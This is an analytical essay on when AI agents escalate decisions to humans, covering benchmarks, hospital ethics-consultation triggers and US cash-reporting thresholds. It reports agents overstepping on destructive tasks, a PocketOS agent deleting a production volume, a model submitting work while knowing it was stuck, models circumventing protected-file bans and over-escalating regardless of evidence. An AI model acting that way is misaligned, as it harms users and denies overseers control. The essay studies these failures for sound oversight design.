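Suppose a charity uses an agent to pay grants from a hardship fund that has $4,000 left this month. A family needs all of it by Friday to avoid eviction. Four pensioners need $1,000 each to repair their heating. The agent has checked every document and is rightly 99% sure that each payment would achieve its purpose. The charity has told it to prevent homelessness and to help as many households as possible, but has never said which matters more.

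The agent should ask a human, but none of the six signals may fire. Paying grants is its ordinary job, so the act isn't on the list. Suppose either payment would be within its $5,000 spending limit. Its confidence is high, it has handled hundreds of similar applications, and a risk classifier would flag neither payment as unusual. Three models might all choose the family.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives an exact test for a conflict of this kind. Let P be the facts of the situation and D₁ and D₂ the two duties. The case is a dilemma if

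$$P\land D_1 \text{ is possible},\quad P\land D_2 \text{ is possible},\quad P\land D_1\land D_2 \text{ is impossible}$$

The charity can pay the family or the four pensioners, but $4,000 won't cover both. In the paper, researchers used a language model to extract 185 possible dilemmas from four classic books and write them as logical statements. A program that checks logical consistency confirmed that 156 of them met all three conditions. The researchers wanted the dilemmas as training material, but a designer could try the same test on live cases.

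The test's weakness is that the program can check only what the statements include. Suppose a heating firm would repair the boilers now and accept payment next month. The charity could then help everyone, but the test would still report a dilemma unless someone had included that option in the statements.

Small changes to the example show how the reasons differ. If the agent doubted that one pensioner's boiler was out of warranty, the problem would be factual, and a call to the manufacturer might solve it without involving anyone at the charity. If the trustees had ruled that evictions come first, that would settle the conflict of values, and the agent could pay the family. But if they had also reserved all grants above $3,000 for their own approval, the agent would have to ask even though the answer was obvious. The trustees would have the right to decide, even if they knew nothing the agent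 didn't.

The threshold formula from the previous section works only for the factual problem. It requires a probability that the agent is right, and nobody has defined "right" for when the charity's two instructions conflict. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju partly get around this by counting a decision as right if it matches what the human would have chosen. The agent could then estimate the chance that the trustees would favour the family, and escalate if that chance was close to 50%.

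This would catch questions on which the trustees are known to be divided. It would be less reliable for a new kind of conflict, because the agent would have no earlier decisions to learn from. It also treats a good prediction as permission, so an agent that is 95% sure how the trustees would vote could act without their vote.

The reason for asking also determines who should receive the question and how to word it. A factual question should go to whoever has the missing information, while a conflict of values should go to someone who can set the charity's priorities. The agent should say that the fund cannot pay for both preventing the eviction and repairing the heating, and ask which comes first. If it asked an administrator "Is this payment correct?", the answer could be yes for either payment.

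Lack of authority is the easiest problem to detect. An organisation can write down which decisions it has delegated, and software can check the list before the agent acts. A conflict of values is harder to detect because the instructions may look compatible until a case arises in which the agent cannot follow all of them.

### Disagreement among reviewers

People with different priorities should answer a real dilemma differently, so a designer might treat disagreement among reviewers as a sign of one. Turan measured how much the three personas played by a language model agreed about the 125 actions. The personas were a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about compliance.

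Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, which Turan describes as moderate. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

P_o is the share of pairs of labels that match, and P_e is the share that would match if each reviewer assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If reviewers used three labels equally often, a pair would agree by chance a third of the time, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that they agreed on about 68% of actions.

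Most of the disagreement involved the pragmatic persona. The cautious and compliance personas agreed fairly well (kappa 0.71), but the pragmatic persona agreed less with both the cautious (0.42) and compliance (0.47) personas. The personas differed mainly in how much risk to accept. A company can settle that with a policy, so these disagreements don't show that the actions posed dilemmas.

The 0.52 figure is weak evidence about people. Turan told the model to be cautious in one role and pragmatic in another, so some of the disagreement came from the instructions. Human reviewers in the same company might agree more because they share training and rules, or less because they know different things about the systems involved.

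Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Turan's set includes 54 actions that were ambiguous by design. Suppose two reviewers judge a set of ordinary actions. Each calls 98% of them safe, and they agree on 98% of the set. They would agree on about 96% by chance, so kappa would be only 0.49. A company comparing its reviewers with Turan's result should therefore also look at raw agreement and the mix of labels.

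The disagreement limits how precisely anyone can grade a trigger. Turan's labels served as the answer key for the rest of the paper, but the majority vote of the three personas matched them on only 74% of actions. If a trigger differs from the key on a quarter of hard cases, some of those differences may be reasonable judgements rather than errors.

Judges may disagree because one lacks a fact, one was careless, they accept different amounts of risk, or they rank two duties differently. Only the last reason suggests a dilemma. A designer could try to isolate it by giving all the judges the same facts, asking them again, and having each name the consideration that decided the case. If they still disagree and name different duties, the case probably needs someone who can set priorities. If they agree once they have the same facts, a human may not be needed.

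Agreement is harder to interpret when the judges are language models. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used a list of 60 values to compare the reasons models and people gave for their judgements of everyday moral dilemmas. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, against 35.2% for people. A panel of models could therefore agree about the charity's grant because every model overlooked a consideration that would have divided the trustees.

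### Whether language models notice dilemmas

Models seem good at noticing that a text raises a moral issue. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested three leading models of the time on more than 100,000 texts from social networks, news and forums, which nearly 700 people had labelled for moral content. The models typically ranked among the best quarter of the human labellers and missed moral content far less often than people.

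A model can notice a moral issue without recognising that it is unresolved. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas about who should receive scarce medical resources, and let them decline to choose. People often declined when the considerations were closely balanced, but the models rarely did. The researchers tried several wordings for the option to decline, including "I need more information".

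These results are from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. People may also decline for reasons that a designer wouldn't want an agent to copy, such as reluctance to take responsibility. Still, the two studies together suggest asking the model to list the duties that apply to a case and assess whether one action can satisfy them all, rather than asking whether it is unsure. A separate rule would then escalate any case in which no single action can. The narrow range of values reported in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* would still be a problem, because the model could leave a relevant duty off the list and the rule would miss any conflict involving it.

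### How hospitals decide when to call an ethicist

Hospitals have long faced the same problem, because the staff closest to a patient may not recognise an ethical conflict or may prefer not to raise it. Some hospitals therefore use set criteria for bringing in an ethics consultant, who helps patients, relatives and staff work through such conflicts. *Two Approaches of 'Proactive Consultation'* lists situations in which consultation is particularly useful, including doubt about whether a patient can still make decisions, conflict between staff and family over a patient's unknown wishes, and uncertainty about whether the right person is deciding for the patient. The first and third of these concern who has the authority to decide, while the second is a disagreement about what to do.

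One approach is to require consultation for a particular act. Since 2013, Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital in Taiwan has required an ethics consultation whenever a patient, relative or member of staff asks to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,150 such patients in intensive care between 2013 and 2020. Only 50 had an advance directive, a document stating what treatment they would want, so someone else often had to speak for them. A rule that waited for staff to report a conflict might have missed many of these cases.

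Over the period, the average time between consultation and withdrawal fell from 5.0 to 2.6 days for neurological patients and from 3.6 to 2.1 days for others. The study had no comparison group without the policy, so other changes in care may explain the fall. The rule also misses cases where relatives and doctors disagree about a patient's care but nobody asks to stop treatment.

Another approach uses time as a rough indicator of trouble. *Do we understand the intervention?* describes a service in which an ethicist reviews a patient's case after five days in intensive care and talks to those involved to find out whether a conflict exists. The service's founders chose this trigger because they had seen that long stays often bring ethical problems. A five-day stay is poor evidence of a dilemma, but it is easy to measure and doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to complain.

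The alternative is to wait until someone identifies a conflict. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, a review of trials, includes one trial of each approach. Andereck and colleagues enrolled patients after five days in intensive care, while Schneiderman and colleagues enrolled patients at seven hospitals once someone had identified a conflict over treatment. Both trials measured outcomes of consultation, such as hospital mortality, but neither measured how many conflicts its entry criteria missed.

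Researchers have compared trigger criteria with actual need in palliative care, which deals with symptoms, distress and difficult decisions in serious illness. *Assessment of Clinical Palliative Care Trigger Status vs Actual Needs* examined nine criteria that hospitals can apply within 48 hours of admission to intensive care, including cardiac arrest, advanced cancer, dementia and worsening organ function. Golestani and Bollig (2026), in *Trigger-Based Referral and Needs Assessment in the Intensive Care Unit*, found only one multicentre study that directly compared such criteria with needs reported by families. The criteria were poor at distinguishing families with serious unmet needs from other families.

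Golestani and Bollig recommend keeping the criteria as one way to prompt a fuller assessment, but not treating them as proof of need or as an automatic reason to call a specialist. The charity could do the same with its grants. Whenever the fund cannot pay every eligible applicant, a staff member would take a minute to check whether the charity's rules decide who comes first, and would call the trustees only if the rules do not.

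## Leaving the escalation decision to the model

A model can also decide when to involve a person. The charity's agent might notice that the fund cannot pay both the family and the pensioners, and ask the trustees which comes first, even if none of the six signals fired. To do this well, a model has to judge how likely it is to be right and weigh a possible error against the burden of asking. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models do either.

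### How eight models chose between acting and escalating

The researchers built four tasks from records of human decisions. Models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. In the first turn of each test, the model read a case and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

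Most prompts also included a hint about accuracy from a simple statistical model, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers compared cases with stronger and weaker hints to see how each model's escalation rate changed with accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

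The right-hand column below shows how much an error would have to cost for each threshold to be the best one, according to the earlier cost formula with a $5 review.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $33 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $63 |
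| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

These prompts gave no costs, so no threshold below 100% is wrong in itself, but a company would inherit the model's threshold without choosing it. If the company replaced GPT-5-nano with the larger GPT-5-mini, its agent would start to act alone on many decisions that it used to escalate. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious, so size doesn't reliably predict how cautious a model will be.

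A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would still escalate most of its decisions even at perfect accuracy. This would be unjustified however harmful errors are, because reviewing a decision that is certain to be right only wastes the reviewer's time. The exact threshold means little, since several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, but a value above 100% does identify models that escalate almost regardless of the evidence.

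The researchers then removed the hint. If a model now escalated as often as it had when the hint implied 90% accuracy, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. The earlier finding that models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations comes from this method. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The method assumes that a model treats its own sense of accuracy like a figure in the prompt. But a model might also escalate less without the hint because the prompt no longer mentions accuracy.

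An overconfident model doesn't always have a low threshold. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, 97%, and still escalated most decisions. A company therefore has to measure both overconfidence and the threshold.

### Stating the costs and training the model

In another test, the prompt stated that a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold for acting. The researchers counted how often two models chose correctly between acting and escalating, with and without extra reasoning before answering.

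| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B. Its predictions improved, but it also escalated less, so it acted alone too often. It improved only when it could reason and the prompt also stated the costs. GPT-5-mini improved with either reasoning or stated costs, perhaps because its lowest setting still allows some reasoning. Even at its best, it made about one choice in eight wrongly, in a test where the prompt supplied both the accuracy and the costs.

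Fine-tuning (further training on examples) did better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations. If the hint implies 70% accuracy and an error costs four times as much as a review, the expected cost of acting is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times the cost of a review, so the model should escalate. At 80% accuracy, it is 0.8 times, so the model should act. The trained model chose correctly at least 98% of the time on every task, including the film task, which it had not seen in training.

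When the researchers removed the hint, the trained model made the right choice about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. This does little harm when errors cost very little or a great deal, because the right choice is then the same for almost any accuracy. When an error cost four times as much as a review, the invented figure nearly always favoured acting, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice.

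An agent at work usually isn't told how likely its next step is to succeed. A hotel could calculate the probability of a cancellation from past bookings, but PocketOS had no record of how often its agent was right to delete a production volume. When a company does have the probability, a line of code can apply the formula, so the model doesn't need to make the decision.

The appendix adds moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and the model predicts which group a survey respondent would save. Content filters excluded the two GPT-5 models from this test. The other six models escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, with or without a hint. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju take this as a sign that models recognise questions with no objectively correct answer.

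Ordinary difficulty could explain much of it, since no model predicted the respondents' choices more than 71% of the time. The best evidence that something else contributed comes from Qwen3.5-9B, which escalated 68% of the dilemmas with a hint even though its 61% accuracy on them was above its usual threshold. The result also contrasts with *Who Gets the Kidney?*, where models rarely declined to choose. However, a car about to kill someone is an obvious dilemma, and the second turn asked the models directly whether to escalate, a prompt the charity's agent would not get.

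### Whether agents ask while they work

Models are less likely to check with the user when they aren't asked whether they should. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 48 everyday situations, such as being told to clean up a downloads folder. In one version, the model saw a proposed action and chose whether to take it, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In the other, it had to do the task with simulated tools, including one for asking the user questions.

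Every model paused to ask less often when it was doing the task. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 40.0% to 6.7%. The two versions of the test differ in several ways (for example, the working model never saw the proposed action), so the experiment doesn't show what caused the drop. Still, the drop is a reason to expect a working agent to escalate less often than the two-turn test suggests.

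Newer models are much better at asking when missing information stops them from finishing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 67% to 91% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the facts, but 1% to 39% when they had to ask for the missing facts.

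On database work, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps. At that rate, it would ask about all four gaps in a typical task in only 14% of attempts, assuming it catches each gap independently. In 45% of what the researchers classed as its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

On the benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 38.3 by December 2026, GPT-6 Astra 65.3, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3 and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, 79.7. These appear to be percentages of tasks solved. The gain is large, but the conditions favour asking, because the agent is told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should consult them, and every task has gaps to find.

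Agents ask users far fewer questions when they can finish a task without noticing what is missing. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that used a web browser for simulated users, who phrased requests in their own words and often left things out. On information tasks with omitted requirements, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a question in more than 5% of cases, and both did so in fewer than a quarter. Of the 609 questions agents asked across the benchmark, 24% concerned something the user had left out. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not restore its performance, so a rule that every agent must ask at least once is unlikely to solve the problem.

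How much agents gain from asking questions also depends on what information is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 48 tasks, leaving out the goal, the background or a restriction on what the agent was allowed to do. They estimated that answering every question the agents asked would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when a restriction was missing.

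Agents that weren't told about the restriction completed 77.5% of tasks, about as many as agents with full instructions, but complied with it in only 4.7% of runs. The low compliance is unsurprising, since they had never seen the rule, but it is worrying that they so rarely asked whether there was one. A missing restriction, unlike a missing goal, doesn't stop the work and so doesn't prompt a question.

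Models don't ask many more questions when the danger is greater, either. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested coding agents on tasks such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, varying how clearly the instructions identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Agents asked more often when the target was unclear. But they acted almost as often when damage could spread through shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than they should have in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the model and the program running it.

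Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent a specific question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, while a larger risk leaves it with no missing fact to ask about. In terms of the threshold formula, these agents responded somewhat to the chance of being wrong and hardly at all to how bad a mistake would be. The study tested smaller or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, so current ones may do better. Models can take the stakes into account when they assess a hypothetical action. In Pochampally's test, making an action irreversible reduced how often models decided to go ahead by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

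### Whether a channel for questions changes what agents do

The comparison by Ji and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that an agent will overstep less if it has an approved way to raise a problem. They ran Codex-5.1-mini in two programs, and it asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode. They conjecture that Codex's built-in tool for asking the user explains the difference.

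The model overstepped in 32.6% of all runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and cautious dry runs more than harmful acts. The programs differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the tool, but it shows that asking more questions doesn't prove a model is acting more safely.

Pochampally describes a more encouraging result from another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, in which agents that asked first exceeded their authority less often. But asking may not be the cause, since a generally careful agent may both ask more and overstep less. A better test would run the same model in the same program with and without the escalation channel, and count harmful acts. Trinh and colleagues made this comparison for errors in ordinary tasks, and found that the GPT models failed in much the same way with or without the channel because they seldom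 noticed that anything was missing.

All these experiments concern unclear instructions. An agent that understands an instruction and objects to it, or has found evidence of wrongdoing, might use an escalation channel quite differently.

### The argument over self-escalation

The main argument for letting a model escalate is that it has context an outside check lacks. It has read the files, seen which attempts failed and followed the conversation with the user. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about roughly 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only about 11% when it had just the task description. An outside check that sees one command at a time would probably miss many of the same gaps. The model can also explain what information it needs, whereas a spending limit can show only that the agent has exceeded it.

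Training can improve a model's ability to ask useful questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for each question that addressed a real gap and penalised it for irrelevant ones. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database work also improved its questions in software work, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of topics to ask about.

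The main objection is that a model is least likely to escalate when it most needs to. It has no reason to escalate a mistake it hasn't detected, as at PocketOS. In Shaikh's simulation, described earlier, escalations fell as confident errors became more common. A badly motivated model also has an incentive not to escalate, since a human could then stop it. Training can discourage escalation even without bad intent. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding agents for completed tasks favours those that act over those that hold back.

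A single agent also can't judge whether its question deserves a busy person's time, since it doesn't know what other agents need. In the model by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, an agent with more work to do while it waits may ask sooner because it loses less by waiting, which adds to the person's load. Wang and colleagues mention OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds that can change when staff are short. A threshold is harder for a company to adjust if it exists only in a model's learned behavior.

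Defenders of self-escalation can reply that it should supplement outside triggers, not replace them. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* combines both, so an irreversible act or a high cost triggers escalation however confident the agent is. Ji and colleagues likewise want models to be trained to ask, programs to make asking easy, and the operating system to include a block that works without the agent's cooperation.

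Suppose outside triggers catch 80 of 100 dangerous actions. If the model escalates half of the other 20, only 10 get through. If it is confidently wrong about all 20, or hides them, 20 get through, the same as with the outside triggers alone. This holds as long as the model can add escalations but never cancel them, and the extra escalations don't crowd out other reviews. A company should also design its outside triggers as if the model will never escalate. If it relaxes them because the model seems good at escalating, it loses protection in the cases the model doesn't escalate.

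The extra questions need not cost much. If only 24% are useful, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, and each costs $5 to review, the company spends about $21 per useful question.

The reply is weaker for cases that outside triggers cannot detect, such as the charity's conflict between two duties. If the agent doesn't ask in these cases, nothing else will stop it. Written rules can cover some of them. The three models that Pochampally tested with explicit policies chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time. When the policies were plainly worded, the models' few mistakes were all unnecessary questions.

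Even then, a model may not follow a rule in its prompt. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found that a written ban on changing protected files stopped two of three coding models from getting around the protection, but the third still sometimes did. The charity's trustees could tell the agent to ask whenever the fund cannot pay every eligible applicant, and have the payment software enforce the same rule. They would still depend on the agent to notice conflicts they had not foreseen and ask about them.

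## Fixed reporting thresholds in finance and how people avoid them

An agent that must notice a problem before asking for help will sometimes miss it. A fixed threshold avoids this failure. For example, US banks must file a Currency Transaction Report (CTR) for cash transactions over $10,000. But customers can also learn the threshold and keep their deposits below it.

### Fifty years of rules and responses

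Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 to make financial institutions help the government detect crime. The Act provided for reports on cash transactions but did not set a dollar threshold. The Treasury set it at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

The simplest way to avoid a report was to split the money. Someone with $18,000 could deposit $9,000 in the morning and $9,000 in the afternoon. In 1987 the Treasury responded by requiring banks to add up each customer's transactions. A bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The total includes transactions at different branches and cash machines.

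Banks disagree about what this rule requires of them. A clerk who accepts $3,000 in the morning can't know whether the same person will bring $8,000 in the afternoon. One large bank that GAO interviewed records who is making any deposit of $500 or more, in case the day's total passes $10,000. Three other large banks don't collect these details for transactions below $10,000.

The daily total also resets each morning, so a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday does not trigger a CTR. These deposits are legal unless the customer makes them in order to avoid a report. Congress made that a crime, called structuring, in 1986, and the government can seize the money. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by TIGTA, the inspector general for the tax authority (the IRS), uses deposits of $9,900 on different days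 as an example of structuring.

The ban on structuring transactions to avoid reports made the customer's purpose matter as well as the amount, and purpose is harder to prove. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to show that the customer knew structuring was illegal. Congress responded by removing the word "willfully" from the law. The government now has to prove that the customer structured the transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and meant to avoid the report. It doesn't have to prove that the money came from crime.

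In 1992 Congress allowed the Treasury to require reports of suspicious activity, and banks must now file a SAR if they believe a customer is splitting transactions to avoid a CTR (structuring). Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, according to GAO.

Some of these reports probably concern people who only wanted privacy. Bank staff told GAO that customers uncomfortable giving personal details for a routine CTR sometimes cancel a large transaction or split it into smaller ones. The bank may then have to file a SAR, which reports a possible crime and includes the customer's details and a written account of the suspicious behaviour.

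The threshold is still useful despite evasion. Many of the officials GAO interviewed said that criminals who avoid CTRs have to behave in ways that other methods can detect. Law enforcement agencies accessed structuring reports more than 450,000 times in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2022. A threshold can therefore help catch people who avoid it as well as people who cross it, but only if someone monitors activity below it.

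### What inflation did to the threshold

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. GAO calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. Anthony, who argues for an adjustment on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that $10,000 could buy two Corvettes when the Treasury set the threshold.

The rule now catches a different kind of transaction, although its wording has stayed the same. A currency transaction report (CTR) used to draw attention to a sum that few people handled in cash, but today it may record a restaurant's takings from a busy weekend. Food shops, restaurants and petrol stations are the three most common types of business in CTRs that name an industry.

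Banks and other institutions filed 12.9 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in fiscal 2002 and 20.9 million in fiscal 2023, an increase of about 62%. Inflation may explain part of the rise, and GAO also mentions software that detects and adds up transactions better than a human teller. The growing use of payment cards may have reduced the number. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) reports about 21.5 million for 2025. If the threshold had kept pace with prices, institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer CTRs in every year since 2014.

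Law enforcement agencies never open most currency transaction reports (CTRs). Institutions filed about 167 million in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and agencies accessed 5.4% of them through the portal run by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects them. GAO derived an average cost of $3.40 per CTR from FinCEN's estimates, which works out to about $63 for each report accessed. Some banks put their cost at between $10 and $81 per CTR, which works out to roughly $185 to $1,500 for each report accessed.

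The 5.4% figure is only a rough guide to how useful the reports are. An officer can download up to 5,000 reports at once without reading them, and the portal counts them all as accessed. An officer can also read a report's main details on the search page without opening it, and the portal doesn't count that. Some agencies also use copies of the data in their own systems. When GAO included those systems for 2023, it found that agencies had accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports that year.

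In 2023 agencies other than the FBI accessed 9.8% of the previous five years' CTRs from money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, but only 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions, although the same threshold applies to both. Banks can exempt some regular business customers, but large banks told GAO that an exemption takes more time, costs more and carries more legal risk than filing the reports.

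FinCEN has set a lower threshold where it is especially concerned about laundering. An order summarised by PolicyRisk (2025) requires some money services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions from $1,000 up to $10,000. An earlier order set the threshold at $200. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, says the $1,000 requirement applies to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico.

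### What a higher threshold would lose

GAO estimates that a $20,000 threshold would have cut CTRs in fiscal 2023 by 65%. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) reports an earlier FinCEN analysis that found the same reduction for 2018. Nearly two thirds of all CTRs therefore concern sums between $10,000 and $20,000, and the dispute is largely about whether those reports are worth having.

Criminal investigators at the IRS think currency transaction reports (CTRs) under $20,000 are useful. In figures released in February, the IRS (2026) reported that the main subject had at least one CTR in 66.8% of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025, and a CTR under $20,000 in nearly half. The median amounts on CTRs used in its investigations were between $12,000 and $12,543. Among investigations based solely on a CTR, 67% or 74%, depending on the years counted, had a main subject with a CTR under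 $20,000 that combined several transactions, according to the IRS data sheet *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026).

Investigators often come across small CTRs, but these figures don't measure how often they need them. A suspect with a CTR for $12,000 may also have one for $40,000, or a SAR that would have led investigators to the same evidence. The median would also be low if investigators chose CTRs at random, because most CTRs are for less than $20,000. Only about 1% of investigations began with a CTR. According to the data sheet, 11.7% began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act, and 9.2% of those began with a CTR.

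A better test would be to remove every CTR under $20,000 from the files of completed investigations and check whether investigators could still have made the case. GAO's survey of law enforcement agencies comes closest to such a test. An estimated 90% could have used SARs instead of CTRs, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. Yet 76% thought a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime.

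The answers are compatible. About a quarter of agencies could have used SARs instead of CTRs, but less efficiently. A bank files a SAR only if it finds something suspicious, while a CTR may record a name or an account that no one had reason to suspect at the time. Officials at Homeland Security Investigations also gave a legal reason for keeping the threshold, saying that a higher one could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold.

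Investigators also argue that a report nobody has read may become useful later. They use CTRs mainly as an archive, searching for a suspect's name to find accounts and associates. When a bank files a report, no one can tell whether its customer will be a suspect in five years. Agencies accessed 5.7% of the CTRs filed between 2014 and 2020 within three years. Some reports do become useful after several years, but by the end of fiscal 2023 agencies had accessed only 7.6% of those filed in fiscal 2014.

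The low access rate is less serious because CTRs form an archive that investigators can search, rather than a queue that someone has to read. As long as the search function works, the archive can hold millions of irrelevant entries without adding to anyone's reading. But banks still have to compile the reports, and the government holds personal details of many people who have done nothing wrong.

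The amount of cash is also a weak guide to which reports investigators will want. In 2023 they accessed 3.4% of CTRs above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below. Raising the threshold would remove reports that are somewhat less likely to be useful, including some that investigators would have used. GAO recommended that FinCEN study the characteristics of unused reports before deciding whether to raise the threshold or widen the exemptions. FinCEN agreed, but IRS investigators disputed GAO's view that the threshold could be raised without making CTRs less valuable to them.

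### Proposals to raise it

The CTR threshold was still $10,000 in September 2026, although Congress and the Treasury were considering a change. GovInfo's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026) records that a House committee sent a bill on the subject to the full House on 19 March. A Senate bill, the STREAMLINE Act, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and require the Treasury to adjust it for inflation every five years, according to the Office of Sen. Kennedy's *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025). PolicySoup's *STREAMLINE Act* lists that bill as still in committee.

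The Treasury set the threshold by regulation, so it could change it without a new law. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reports that FinCEN's director told members of Congress in July that senior Treasury officials might do so. PYMNTS reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was also considering how long a bank has known its customer.

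A $30,000 threshold would restore less than half of the original value. The adjustment every five years may matter more in the long run. If prices rise by 3% a year, an adjusted threshold would lose about 14% of its value in five years and then recover it, whereas the present threshold only loses value. Considering how long a bank has known its customers could remove many reports about established restaurants and shops, but it would also make old accounts more attractive to launderers.

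### Measuring threshold gaming

Economists measure threshold gaming by looking for "bunching", an unusually large number of cases just below a threshold. They estimate how many cases would fall in each range if the threshold did not exist, and compare that with the actual number.

Suppose a disclosure rule applies to companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) above $75 million. The number of companies falls steadily as float increases, so an analyst fits a smooth trend to the ranges well away from $75 million and extends it through the range around the threshold. The figures below are invented.

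| Public float | Companies expected | Companies observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60–65 million | 108 | 108 | 0 |
| $65–70 million | 102 | 102 | 0 |
| $70–75 million | 96 | 141 | +45 |
| $75–80 million | 90 | 57 | −33 |
| $80–85 million | 84 | 72 | −12 |
| $85–90 million | 78 | 78 | 0 |

There are 45 more companies than expected just below the threshold and 45 fewer just above it. The simplest explanation is that 45 companies held their float down to avoid the rule. That would be about a quarter of the 174 companies expected to have floats between $75 million and $85 million.

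Economists can also infer how costly a rule is from the size of the gap, because companies move further to avoid a costlier rule. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found bunching below several US public-float thresholds introduced between 1992 and 2012, and used it to estimate that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. It also concluded that these costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

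In *Size Management by European Private Firms to Minimize Proprietary Costs of Disclosure*, Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya (2018) found that private European companies also keep their size below the thresholds at which they would have to publish more of their accounts. They link this to the cost of giving competitors useful information. European rules generally measure size by assets, turnover and number of employees, and a company moves into the next category when it exceeds two of the three limits. A company with high turnover can therefore avoid the stricter rules by holding down its assets and staff.

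Both studies concern lawful businesses with professional accountants, so criminals are not the only ones who game thresholds. People are likely to do so wherever crossing a threshold is burdensome and they can control the figure the rule uses.

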